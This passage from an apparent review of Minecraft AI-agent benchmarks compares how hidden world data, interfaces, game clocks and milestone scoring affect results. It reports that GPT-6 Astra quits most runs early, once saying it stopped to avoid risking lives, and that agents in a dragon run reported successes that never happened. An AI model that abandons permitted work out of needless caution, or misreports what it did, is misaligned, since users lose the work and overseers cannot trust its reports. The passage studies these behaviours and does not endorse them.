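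*MP5* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) closed two of the routes. It criticises earlier agents as "all-seeing" and has its planning model query a vision model, for example about whether a pig is in view. But the code that carries out the plan picks its targets from MineDojo's grid of surrounding blocks, which includes blocks behind rock. The grid reaches only five blocks in each direction, so this leak is much smaller than ADAM's or MineLand's. The assessment of MP5 is also less certain, because part of its interface code is not public.

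The Google DeepMind agents that killed the Ender Dragon could also get hidden facts through the programs they wrote, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state and wrote down rules, such as approaching only while it is perched. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of tools with similar access to hidden blocks, but labels that set as privileged and reports its scores separately.

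### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues wanted one standard for all three routes. They call an agent evidence-closed if the world affects its decisions, including those its tools make, only through facts the agent has evidence for.

To apply the standard, the experimenter first chooses a rule for what counts as evidence. The software then keeps a record of known facts, K, and updates it as the game goes on:

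K_t = U(K_{t−1}, ξ_t)

Here ξ_t is an event at tick t, such as a block coming into view or a pickaxe striking stone, and U is the chosen rule. Each position in the world counts as a known block, known air or unknown, so a tool can't treat unexplored space as empty. The agent's total evidence, E_t, consists of the history of these records, its own position, health and inventory over time, and any screenshots it has requested. The agent is evidence-closed if

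P(d_t | E_t, x) = P(d_t | E_t, x′)

for every decision d_t and any two worlds x and x′ that have given it the same evidence. P stands for probability, since a language model may choose differently each time.

Suppose two worlds are identical except that a diamond lies behind the left wall of a cave in one and behind the right wall in the other. An agent that has not seen the diamond must be equally likely to dig left in both worlds, though it can still find the diamond by luck. This condition is a form of "non-interference", the computer security requirement that secret data must not affect what an outsider can observe. It restricts only the agent's decisions, so unseen lava still burns an agent that digs into it.

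EviCraft enforces the standard in the game server. The agent is a separate program that can look things up in K, call a tool, wait or request a screenshot. It has no command for reading the world directly. The tools run on the server and choose targets and routes from K. If a route leads into unknown space, the bot stops before the first unknown block and replans using what it finds there.

With this arrangement, nobody has to inspect the agent's own code. If every available command is evidence-closed, any program built from those commands is too. Each decision depends only on the program's starting state and the evidence so far, and each result reaches the program only as new evidence. The argument holds only if the agent starts with no knowledge of the particular world. The OpenKAGE experiment that passed notes to new agents in the same world would not meet this condition, because the notes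 could include the location of ore that the new agents had never seen.

### Line of sight and loaded chunks

The experiments compare two rules for what enters the record K. Under the line-of-sight rule, which Yi and colleagues call "perception-grounded", the server casts rays from the bot's eyes in every direction, up to 64 blocks. It records the first solid surface each ray hits, the air in front of that surface and any creature a ray reaches, along with whatever the bot touches, breaks or places. Facts expire after 400 ticks (twenty seconds) without a new sighting.

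Rays can miss small gaps, which would make the search harder than it should be. To check this, the researchers compared the rays with a denser sensor that did four times as much work. While the bot walked, the normal rays recorded 97.9% of the blocks the denser sensor detected within 32 blocks on the surface, and 99.7% in caves.

Under the loaded-chunk rule, which the researchers call "loaded-state", the record contains every block and creature in the chunks that the server is currently sending. This area extends four chunks in each direction and from the bottom of the world to the top. The record imitates what a Mineflayer program can read.

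Even under the line-of-sight rule, the bot sees behind its back and in total darkness, and it knows the exact type of every visible block. The comparison therefore tests whether an agent can decide where to look, but provides little evidence of whether it could recognise diamond ore in a picture.

### Testing for leaks with paired worlds

Yi and colleagues checked that the software followed its own rules by building pairs of worlds that differ in a fact the agent cannot know. A fixed script, with no language model involved, gives the same commands in both.

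In one test, the bot stands in a sealed cobblestone room with an iron pickaxe. A diamond ore lies outside the room, in a different place in each of two worlds. The script queries the location of diamond ore and then orders the bot to collect it. Under the line-of-sight rule, the bot has no record of the ore and mines nothing in either world. Under the loaded-chunk rule, it mines the ore in both. In a control test, the bot sees the ore first and then mines it under both rules, which shows that the collection command works.

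Another pair of worlds gives the bot a false belief. The bot sees a sheep, the researchers hide it behind a wall, and in one of the two worlds they also move it six blocks. The script then orders the bot to shear it. Under the line-of-sight rule, the bot heads for the old position in both worlds and fails where the sheep has moved. This failure is correct, because the bot could go straight to the new position only by using information it had not perceived. Under the loaded-chunk rule, it shears the sheep in both worlds. In a third pair, the researchers turn a gap on the bot's route to stone while the bot cannot see the gap. Under the line-of-sight rule, the bot's first plan still treats the gap as air.

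All twelve scripted cases, including checks on forgetting and on each route separately, produced the results the researchers had specified beforehand. Twelve cases can't cover every command in every situation, so the separation between the agent's program and the server is the stronger safeguard.

### Scores under the two rules

The main task, Survival, gives the agent one hour of game time and 22 milestones. The agent's score is the value of the highest milestone it reaches: 130 points for an iron pickaxe, 150 for a diamond, 180 for obsidian, 210 for entering the Nether and 300 for activating the portal to the dragon's islands. A second task, Discovery, gives the agent two hours to collect as many different kinds of item as possible. The game pauses while the model computes its next action.

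Six language models used the same harness, writing short programs that call 46 ready-made abilities. Each model played ten worlds five times under each rule, for 600 Survival runs in total. Yi and colleagues compared the two rules within each world and then averaged the differences, so that an unusually easy world could not favour one rule.

| Model | Survival, line of sight | Survival, loaded chunks | Difference | Item types, line of sight | Item types, loaded chunks |
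|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | +43.6 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | +37.2 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | +40.0 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | +32.2 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | +35.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | +10.0 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

The choice of rule affected scores more than the choice among the top four models. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the three Flash models by 15 to 18 points under the line-of-sight rule, but every Flash model scored higher with loaded chunks than Kimi did without them. A ranking that mixed the two interfaces could put a weaker model first.

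Under the line-of-sight rule, the Flash models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached obsidian in at most 4%. They had enough time to continue, since a typical run still had about three quarters of its hour left after the iron pickaxe. With a second hour, DeepSeek's model raised its diamond rate from 32% to 46%, but its score rose by only 7.4 points and was still 29.8 points below its one-hour score with loaded chunks.

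The harness also gives the agents written guides on how to search, which list the depths at which ores occur and recommend branch mining, in which a player digs a series of tunnels to expose as much rock as possible. In Discovery, DeepSeek's model searched without much success under the line-of-sight rule, digging without a known target about 140 times per run, compared with about 20 times with loaded chunks.

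Qwen 3.5 9B gained so little that the true difference could be zero. It averaged 46 under the line-of-sight rule, close to the score for making a wooden pickaxe, and knowing where the diamonds are does not help an agent that rarely makes the tools to mine them.

The Discovery results help rule out the possibility that loaded chunks made all the tools work better. For the five larger models, the number of item types that depend on ores, deep rock or other dimensions rose by 27% to 93%, and the number that depend on creatures or treasure chests rose by 52% to 69%. The number that come directly from surface blocks rose by only 7% to 15%. The number made from surface materials changed by −5% to +20%, with no consistent direction across models.

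All the results in the table came from one harness, and another might search better. Yi and colleagues repeated the Survival test with DeepSeek's model in a simpler harness that makes one tool call at a time and has no written guides. The difference between the rules was 43.6 points with the same abilities and 55.2 with more basic tools, so it does not depend on the original harness. They could not run Voyager under the line-of-sight rule because its code expects the loaded chunks, so the study does not show how much of Voyager's published performance came from hidden blocks.

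### One stage at a time

An agent that takes a long time to find iron has less time to look for diamonds, so the results of a full run reflect both the difficulty of each step and earlier delays. Yi and colleagues therefore split the route into eleven stages and supplied the tools each stage requires. DeepSeek's model attempted every stage 30 times under each rule.

In the five stages where nothing was hidden, such as cutting logs or building a portal from supplied obsidian, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the line-of-sight rule and 149 of 150 with loaded chunks. The results for the other six were very different:

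| Stage | Line of sight | Loaded chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Ten obsidian | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Find a Nether fortress | 7 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Kill blazes for powder | 2 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Find and activate the End portal | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The blaze stage starts inside a fortress, so the main difficulty is fighting, and the model usually died under both rules. The other five stages require it to find something hidden, and most failures under the line-of-sight rule came from running out of time. In one attempt at the diamond pickaxe, the agent travelled about 466 blocks over fifteen minutes of game time without finding a diamond. An agent with access to the loaded chunks started from the same spot, mined three nearby deposits and had the pickaxe in 64 seconds.

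To test whether the diamond stage was possible with so little information, the researchers asked 30 volunteers to try it. The volunteers knew the basic rules of Minecraft but had no practice run. They used the same commands as the model, through a web page that drew the line-of-sight record as a three-dimensional scene. They succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, twice as many as the model, and ran out of time in the other eight.

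People found the diamonds more often from the same facts, perhaps because they made better decisions about where to dig, or because the three-dimensional picture was easier to use than the model's text records. All of these stage tests, including the human one, took place in a single world, with a fixed starting point for each stage. Thirty attempts there show how reliably an agent performs in that world, but the results could be quite different in one where the nearest diamond is closer or farther away.

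### What closes the gap

The two rules differ in more than whether rock blocks the view. Loaded chunks also cover a different range, and their contents do not drop out of the record after twenty seconds. Yi and colleagues changed these features one at a time and calculated how much of the gap each change closed:

share of gap = (score after the change − line-of-sight score) ÷ (loaded-chunk score − line-of-sight score)

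For DeepSeek's model, the full gap is 37.2 points (176.8 versus 139.6). When the researchers let the rays pass through solid blocks but kept the 64-block range and the twenty-second memory, the score rose from 139.6 to 174.2, so seeing through rock accounts for about 93% of the gap. The diamond rate rose from 32% to 86%. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the same change closed 96% of the gap.

When the researchers limited the loaded-chunk rule to blocks within 32 blocks of the bot, as in Voyager's tools, 98% of the gap remained. Letting the line-of-sight agent remember blocks for the rest of the run added only one point, which is well within chance variation.

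They also tested a less generous line-of-sight rule that limited the bot's sight to a 110-degree cone in front of it. DeepSeek's model lost 12.8 points, and its diamond rate fell to 10%. An agent with an ordinary camera view would therefore probably gain even more from loaded chunks than the main results suggest. They did not test how much darkness or mistakes in recognising blocks would add to this effect.

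The most important test for existing agents opened only the tool route. Tools could read loaded chunks and report what they found, while the model's prompts and its own questions followed the line-of-sight rule. Opening this route alone closed 70% of the gap for DeepSeek's model and 98% for GLM, though the uncertainty ranges are wide (48% to 92% for DeepSeek's model and 81% to 121% for GLM). GLM's figure also averages two opposite effects. Compared with runs where all three routes were open, GLM found diamonds more often (88% of runs versus 76%) but reached obsidian less often (26% versus 38%).

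Much of the effect for DeepSeek's model came from a command that digs a tunnel until a certain kind of block appears. In 737 of 851 calls, the command returned a target's coordinates before the bot had broken any blocks. When the researchers limited that one lookup to what the bot had seen, the share fell from 70% to 48%.

Removing hidden facts from the prompt, as Yu and Lu did, can therefore leave most of the advantage. However, the percentages do not apply directly to their agent or to MP5, because those systems have different tools. MP5's five-block grid reveals far less than a search of every loaded chunk.

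### Loaded chunks as a stand-in for sight

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also aims to stop agents from using hidden information, but sets much looser limits. The benchmark tests companions that help a human player. Eight experienced players supplied 44 requests, such as fetching a pickaxe from a named chest or harvesting wheat for bread. An agent running on GPT-4o attempted them through Mineflayer and failed 71 of the 216 smaller steps involved, or about 33%.

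Under the benchmark's "bounded-knowledge policy", the agent may not use administrator commands to teleport or give itself items, read the world seed or a map of the whole world, or scan beyond the loaded chunks. A run that breaks the policy is invalid. Mohan Doss and colleagues describe the loaded chunks as "a practical proxy for line of sight".

The policy blocks some serious shortcuts, but the loaded chunks are a poor approximation of what the agent could see underground. They include all the rock beneath its feet, and EviCraft's results suggest that most of the benefit comes from ore well inside the loaded area. One step in the benchmark asks the agent to look around and identify all visible coal. Mineflayer can also return coal inside solid rock, so success at mining coal or iron in this benchmark isn't evidence that the agent searched for it.

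The agent's access to hidden facts, such as ore that no player could see, probably has little effect on the overall failure rate. Many of the requests involve a chest, a farm or a building site whose location the player already knows, and the most common causes of failure were faulty code and mishandled tools. Six failures came from phrases such as "the block I'm looking at", where the agent could not tell which block the player meant.

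## Experiments that change the interface and keep the model

Faldor and colleagues describe a run in which four Google DeepMind agents, playing through Mineflayer, had iron tools after 14 minutes. In November 2026, Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 two hours to make iron tools using screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, and it passed 2 of the 15 checks. The difference can't be attributed to the interface alone, because the runs also differ in the model, the number of agents, the harness and the starting position.

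Comparing scores from different papers rarely isolates the effect of an interface. A score depends on what the agent observes, which actions it has, the world clock (the rule for when game time passes), the model and the harness, and two papers rarely share more than one or two of these. To measure the interface's effect, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks and change one part at a time. EviCraft did this for hidden facts, and LiveCraft, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, does it for observation, action and the clock.

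### One set of tasks, three interfaces

LiveCraft splits the route to the Ender Dragon into eight stages, from wood and shelter to the dragon fight. Each stage starts from a saved world that already contains the necessary equipment, so an agent that can't find iron can still be tested in the Nether. One longer task starts with an empty inventory and gives the agent ten hours to kill the dragon. The other tasks are 70 maps that players built for each other, such as mazes, escape rooms, jumping courses and "droppers", in which the player steers a long fall into water. The default set has 29 tasks: the eight stages, the ten-hour run and 20 of the maps. The agent gets two hours of real time per stage and two or three per map. A separate program reads the game's state and awards up to 100 points per task for partial progress.

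The agents play these tasks through three interfaces:

| | Screen | Basic tools | High-level tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | screenshots, 960 × 540 pixels | text: own state, unhidden blocks and creatures, remembered map | text: the same, plus everything in the loaded chunks |
| Moving | hold keys for up to 20 seconds | walk to a point up to 64 blocks away | plan long routes, digging and bridging on the way |
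| Mining | aim and hold the button | one visible block within reach | find, reach, mine and pick up a given number |
| Crafting | by mouse | one recipe, by name | a recipe and everything it requires |
| Between commands | player stands still | player stands still | in real time, player eats and evades danger automatically |

The high-level tools reveal buried ore, as a Mineflayer search does, but the basic tools don't. Some high-level tools also carry out whole parts of the game, such as finding the stronghold or shooting the dragon. Xie and colleagues adapted the high-level tools from a toolkit by AI Bengineering, the project whose agent killed the dragon in September.

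Each interface has a real-time and a turn-based setting. In real time, the game continues while the model generates a response, which took 14 to 45 seconds per call on average in the screen runs of the stages. In the turn-based setting, game time passes only while an action runs.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, both harnesses designed mainly for programming. Differences between GPT-6 Astra's results and those of the other three could therefore come from the model or the harness. Comparing one model across interfaces avoids this problem because the harness stays the same.

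### What the interface did to the scores

Average scores on the eight stages varied enormously:

| Interface and clock | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, real time | 27.7 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 11.5 |
| Screen, paused | 21.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 | 15.8 |
| Basic tools, real time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 |
| Basic tools, paused | 70.5 | 45.2 | 81.0 | 75.7 |
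| High-level tools, real time | 95.5 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| High-level tools, paused | 95.5 | 83.8 | 94.1 | 87.2 |

No system fully solved any of the 29 default tasks from the screen in real time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the four systems, averaged 30.3 on the eight stages this way. With the same time limits, it averaged 51.2 with basic tools and 98.9 with high-level tools, where it fully solved seven stages. In the ten-hour run, it scored 32.9 from the screen, 48.7 with basic tools and 89.5 with high-level tools. With high-level tools and a paused world, it killed the dragon, the only time any system did so in that task.

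Systems playing from the screen earned most of their points in the opening stages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.3 on wood and shelter and 76.9 on stone tools and food, but no system scored above 20 on iron tools, diamonds or the Nether. Three systems scored 50 on the search for the stronghold without reaching it, because half of that stage's checks cover crafting and throwing eyes of ender, which point to the stronghold.

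The screen agents also slowed down early. They earned 13.1 of their average 20.6 points in the first quarter of a run and only 3.5 in the second half, when agents with basic tools earned 12.6. Xie and colleagues suspect that memory is partly why, because the basic tools keep a map and notes, while a screen agent has to remember where it has been.

The high-level tools, which Xie and colleagues built for survival play, helped much less on the community maps. On the stages, switching from basic to high-level tools in real time added 47 to 59 points for every system. On the 20 maps, it added 11.2 points for Claude Opus 5.5 (from 28.4 to 39.6) and less than 4 for each of the others. A command that gathers iron or crafts a pickaxe has little use in a maze. The near-perfect stage scores therefore partly reflect the toolkit. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48 turns per stage with high-level tools and 387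 with basic ones, because the high-level tools' code made many of the decisions between turns.

The jump from 51.2 to 98.9 also has several causes that this comparison can't separate. The high-level tools reveal buried ore, plan routes through rock, and keep the player alive while the model computes its next action. EviCraft's results suggest that revealing buried ore helps a lot on its own, but they come from a different harness and different tasks.

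### Separating what the agent sees from what it can do

Basic tools replace the screenshots with text and the keyboard with commands. To find out which change matters, Xie and colleagues paused the world and tested the other two combinations as well. For Claude Opus 5.5, the average stage scores were:

| | Keyboard and mouse | Tool actions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

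Text alone added 0.2 points, and tool actions alone took away 5.8. If the two effects simply added up, an agent with both would score 38.4 + 0.2 − 5.8 = 32.8. It scored 81.0, so combining them was worth another 48.2 points:

extra from combining = 81.0 − 38.6 − 32.6 + 38.4 = 48.2

How much of the gap comes from seeing and how much from acting therefore depends on which interface change comes first. If the text comes first, seeing accounts for 0.2 points and acting for 42.4. If the tools come first, seeing accounts for 48.4 points and acting for −5.8.

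The likely reason is that each change leaves a different difficult step in place. With screenshots and tool actions, the agent can order the game to mine a block but has to identify the block by its pixel coordinates. The server selects whatever lies at that pixel, so an agent that misjudges the picture mines the wrong thing. With text and a keyboard, the agent knows where the block is but has to control its own movement. To reach a log three blocks east and four blocks south, it has to face 37 degrees east of due south, hold the forward key for the right time and then aim. With text and tool actions, the agent avoids both difficulties because it can copy the log's coordinates from the observation into the command.

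The other models show different patterns:

| Model | Screenshots, keyboard | Screenshots, tools | Text, keyboard | Text, tools | Extra from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 81.0 | +48.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 75.7 | +47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 70.5 | +19.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 21.4 | 24.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 | −2.9 |

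GPT-6 Astra's results resemble Claude Opus 5.5's, except that text alone helped it somewhat. DeepSeek's model improved with either change and improved more with both. GLM more than doubled its score with text, and adding tool actions then made almost no difference, so something other than keyboard control was probably limiting its score.

Claude Opus 5.5 was also the only model that did better with screenshots plus a short text readout than with text alone. The readout gives the player's position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block it is aiming at. With this combination, the model scored 55.8 when using a keyboard and mouse, 17 points more than with either screenshots or text alone. It apparently uses information in the screenshots that the list of blocks leaves out, such as the layout of the terrain, but also benefits from exact numbers.

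The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the interface. When the model receives screenshots and acts through tools, it controls a bot that has no screen of its own. The screenshots therefore come from a spectator's copy of the game, which lacks the usual health and item indicators, and a strip along the bottom replaces them. Any confusion this caused would make tool actions look worse. The text interface also includes memory tools, so it gives the model more than a description of the current scene.

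Chance is a bigger concern, because Xie and colleagues ran each combination only once per stage. Each average in the table comes from eight runs, so one stage going from complete failure to complete success changes it by 12.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5's loss of 5.8 points with tool actions could easily be luck, but a gain of 42 points is much too large to explain that way.

### The same question in other environments

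*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied only how agents entered their actions. It tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man, Tetris and a Minecraft clone. Every agent received screenshots, and the game paused while the model thought. Some agents pressed keys and clicked, while others gave commands such as "move forward", which the software translated into key presses. Five models played both ways, and their average progress differed by less than two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made 38.3% progress with keys and 39.3% with commands.

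This fits LiveCraft's finding that better actions help an agent little if it still has to read the screen. But GameWorld's commands were hardly easier to use than the keys, because each stood for a single key press or a similarly small action, and the rules excluded commands like "craft a workbench".

Ouyang and colleagues also repeated the whole benchmark ten times with two of the models, and the overall progress score typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between repetitions. An average over eight tasks varies about 4.6 times as much as an average over 170 (√(170/8)). If LiveCraft's stages were as unpredictable as these games, its averages would typically vary by 2 to 5 points from luck alone.

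*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) kept the actions fixed and removed the images. Its agents do chores in a simulated home using commands such as "find mug" and "put sink", and the software handles all the walking and aiming. The agent has to notice problems along the way, such as a dirty mug or a full sink, and change its plan. All but the weakest models succeeded more than twice as often with images as without them.

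In LiveCraft, by contrast, three of the four models did better with text than with screenshots. The results differ because the text in the two benchmarks contains different information. LiveCraft's text lists the blocks, creatures and items around the player. AsgardBench's standard feedback indicates only whether the agent's last action worked, so an agent without images has no direct way to find out that the mug is dirty. Describing an experiment as "text versus images" is therefore too crude, because the result depends on which facts each format includes.

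### Stopping the clock

In LiveCraft, pausing the world only modestly helped agents that play from the screen, even though a player who stands still for half a minute at night is an easy target for a zombie. Three systems gained between 4 and 9 points, DeepSeek's model lost 6.7, and none solved a stage. DeepSeek's entire loss came from the stone tools and food stage, where its score fell from 76.9 to 23.1. Each stage was run only once, so that drop could be due to a single unlucky attempt.

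The paused runs also covered much less game time. LiveCraft's two-hour limit applies to real time, so it keeps running while the game is paused for the model to think. Claude Opus 5.5's stage runs averaged 63 minutes of game time in the real-time runs and 19 minutes in the paused runs. GLM's averaged 107 minutes and 3 minutes, yet GLM scored higher in the paused runs, which suggests that most of the 107 minutes were idle.

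Deaths fell from between 3 and 27 per run to about one, mostly because the play time was shorter. The four systems together died 10.5 times per hour of game time in the real-time runs and 5.7 times in the paused runs. The lower rate is based on only 27 deaths, though, and GLM's rate doubled.

GameWorld has the opposite imbalance. It limits agents to 100 actions, so an agent in its real-time version gets extra game time while it thinks. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the real-time and paused versions because of this extra time. The larger of two Qwen models made 33.2% progress with keys in real time and averaged 30.4% when the game paused. An experiment can give both versions the same number of decisions or the same amount of game time, but it can do both only if the paused agent also spends time waiting.

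Pausing made a much larger difference with LiveCraft's basic tools. Every system gained at least 10 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 51.2 to 81.0. These agents could already observe and act reliably, so the delay between commands may have been their main remaining limitation. Pausing had no consistent effect with high-level tools, probably because those tools already protect the player while the model thinks.

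Pausing the game also helps more on some maps than on others. Six of the 20 default maps require fast reactions, such as timed jumps or combat, and agents playing them in real time averaged 5 points or less with every interface. Pausing raised the average to 11.2 with basic tools and 7.7 with high-level ones, but only to 1.9 for agents that played from the screen. On the 14 slower maps, basic tools raised the real-time average from 9.6 to 28.0, and pausing added nothing further. Results on a benchmark made up mostly of puzzles would therefore show little effect from pausing.

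### An agent that stops early

GPT-6 Astra's low scores when playing from the screen are hard to interpret because it usually quit early. It ended all 16 of its screen-based stage runs after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes allowed, and reported that it had not finished. Across all interfaces, it ended 108 of its 168 runs on stages and maps early, typically after 15 minutes. On one dropper map, it wrote that it had "stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives".

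Quitting early distorts the comparison between interfaces. In the ten-hour task with basic tools, GPT-6 Astra quit after 31 minutes in real time and scored 7.9. With the world paused, it used the full ten hours and scored 43.4. The pause may have made the game easier, or the model may have kept going for some other reason. The same two explanations are possible for its 47-point gain on the stages when the world was paused.

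Xie and colleagues conclude that early stopping causes the low scores, since GPT-6 Astra does about as well as the other systems when it keeps playing. But it mostly kept playing in the easier settings, so poor progress could also be causing it to stop. Restarting the agent whenever it quits early would help to separate the two effects. Running it in Claude Code would also show whether the early stopping comes from the model or from Codex, though Xie and colleagues cite a biology benchmark in which the same model's typical run lasted 33 minutes out of a possible six hours.

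### The opposite ranking in Mine Odyssey

GPT-6 Astra came first in another Minecraft benchmark from autumn 2026, *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark used 30 replicas of real places, including the White House, central Zürich and the Titanic. Agents had to visit named spots in a given order, finding their own way through doors and up stairs. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and none of the other six models completed much more than 50%.

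The interface combines visual input with scripted control. Agents see screenshots and can open a map, and the world keeps running while they think. They can use the keyboard and mouse, give commands such as "press forward for two seconds", and combine those commands in a script. In the replica of New York's Plaza Hotel, GPT-6 Astra climbed one turn of a staircase with four short walks and turns, then wrote a loop that repeated the pattern three times and took it up another 24 blocks. An agent in LiveCraft's screen setting can't write such a loop and must send each movement in a separate call.

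The two benchmarks rank the models differently, but they don't contradict each other. Mine Odyssey has no monsters, crafting or digging, so it mostly tests navigation. All its models use the same harness, which has no command for giving up. Mine Odyssey also ran GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum, while LiveCraft ran both at medium. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the older Claude Opus 5's task completion rate from 35.0% to 50.6%, a bigger difference than the one between the top two models.

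Cao and colleagues also changed what appeared on the screen. When they displayed the player's position, a small local map and markers for distant destinations, the score of DeepSeek's model rose from 23.9% to 30.0%. When they instead drew a green trail along the ground to the destination, the model scored 21.1%. With 180 tasks, chance can move a result by about three points, so the trail may have made no difference. Even so, I find it surprising that a visible route to the goal did not clearly help. Cao and colleagues see a gap between recognising guidance and acting on it, much as Claude Opus 5.5 failed to benefit from text when it had to steer directly.

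### One planning method on two platforms

An interface can also affect what an agent learns. In *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a method called XENON on both MineRL and Mineflayer. Its planner is a small language model whose initial guesses about which items each tool or material requires are often wrong. The agent corrects these guesses by trying to obtain items, but it learns only whether each attempt succeeded, not why it failed.

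After 400 episodes, XENON had exactly the right list of requirements for about 60% of 67 items in MineRL and 90% in Mineflayer. The planning method was the same, but the plans were carried out by STEVE-1, which plays from the screen, in MineRL and by hand-written code in Mineflayer. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the platform, the observations and the controller.

The controller matters because a clumsy one makes correct knowledge look wrong. For each item, XENON can try to mine, craft or smelt it, and it rules out an action when

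failures ≥ successes + 2

If the controller fails half the time, the first two attempts at a correct action will both fail in a quarter of cases, and XENON will wrongly rule the action out. If the controller fails only one time in twenty, this happens once in 400 cases. When XENON has ruled out all three actions, it treats its list of requirements as wrong and changes it, even if the list was right.

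The platform also changed how the methods ranked, so a study on either one alone would have given a misleading picture of which approach learns better. A rival method based on ADAM collects plenty of every known resource before trying a new item. In Mineflayer it got about 60% of the items right, while a method that has the language model correct its own mistakes got about 40% on both platforms. In MineRL, STEVE-1 couldn't gather as much material, and the ADAM method fell to about 10%, below even the simplest method in the test.

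The clearest case is six items that use redstone, a mineral that works like electrical wiring. XENON learned the requirements for five of them in Mineflayer and none in MineRL. When Lee and colleagues supplied the correct requirements in MineRL, though, XENON obtained redstone items in 75% of attempts. STEVE-1 could carry out a correct plan, but it couldn't gather the large stocks of material that XENON collects when it hasn't learned what an item requires.

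## Scoring progress by milestones

Even when an agent plays from screenshots, evaluations use a verifier, a separate program that reads the game's internal state to check whether the agent has reached a milestone. Screenshots do not show a diamond outside the hotbar until the agent opens its inventory, and a program that judged progress from them would make mistakes of its own.

### What the verifier checks

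EviCraft (Yi and colleagues) sends its scorer the true game state every 20 ticks and at the end of each action, over a connection the agent has no credentials for. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent up to 20 recent frames. After each step, its verifier receives the player's position and direction, the inventory, and the blocks and creatures inside chosen box-shaped regions. The test remains visual as long as none of this data reaches the agent.

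The verifier then applies simple rules, and each has a weak point:

| Task | MineExplorer's rule | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Make an iron sword | the inventory contains one | the agent may have found it in a chest |
| Kill a spider | no spider remains inside a box | the spider may have walked out |
| Place a crafting table | at least one stands inside a box | it may be in a useless spot |
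| Find a landmark | the player is within 16 blocks and roughly facing it | a wall may block the view |

In their instructions for writing rules, Ju and colleagues warn about the spider and recommend a box that extends 15 to 20 blocks in each direction. MC-EvoBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Song and colleagues, has a looser rule for building a lit shelter. The rule checks the 245 positions around the player and requires a torch, at least 60 positions that are not air, enough light and little open sky. An agent could pass by putting a torch in a cave, without building anything.

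Some conditions may already be met before the agent acts. In MC-EvoBench's main tests, an agent that took no actions passed 1.5% of the stages, perhaps because some stages start with the target, such as coal, already in view. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without a do-nothing baseline.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for a verifier. During the dragon run that Faldor and colleagues describe, one agent's program reported a success that had not happened, and one second after burning to death, another agent reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. The server's record of the win does not rely on agents' reports.

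### Two runs, five scores

Suppose a test gives an agent one hour to find a diamond. The test has six milestones, with point values from EviCraft: log (10), wooden pickaxe (40), stone pickaxe (70), iron ingot (100), iron pickaxe (130) and diamond (150).

In a hypothetical "chest run", the agent wanders for ten minutes before it gets a log. At minute 40 it finds an iron pickaxe in a village chest, and at minute 55 it mines a diamond. In a hypothetical "crafting run", the agent gets a log at minute 1, a wooden pickaxe at minute 3, a stone pickaxe at minute 6, an iron ingot at minute 14 and an iron pickaxe at minute 15. It then searches for 45 minutes without finding a diamond.

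| Score | Formula | Chest run | Crafting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 1 if the agent reached the goal, otherwise 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Deepest milestone | S(T) = highest points reached by the end, T | **150** | 130 |
| Share of milestones | milestones reached ÷ milestones in the test | 3/6 = 50% | **5/6 = 83%** |
| Distinct items | number of different items ever held | 9 | **31** |
| Area under the progress curve | ∫ S(t) dt ÷ (150 × T) | 0.33 | **0.74** |

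The area is the average of the deepest-milestone score over the hour, as a fraction of the maximum. For the chest run it is

(10 × 30 + 130 × 15 + 150 × 5) ÷ (150 × 60) = 3,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.33

and for the crafting run it is

(10 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 70 × 8 + 100 × 1 + 130 × 45) ÷ 9,000 = 6,650 ÷ 9,000 = 0.74

The chest run scores higher on the first two measures and lower on the other three. Final success is the right measure if only the diamond matters, but it gives the crafting run no credit for making every tool on the way. The deepest milestone does not reflect how the agent reached it, while the area also rewards speed. Counting distinct items suits a test of breadth, though an agent can raise its count by collecting the same object in several kinds of wood. Yi and colleagues checked for this in EviCraft by merging such variants, and their conclusions did not change.

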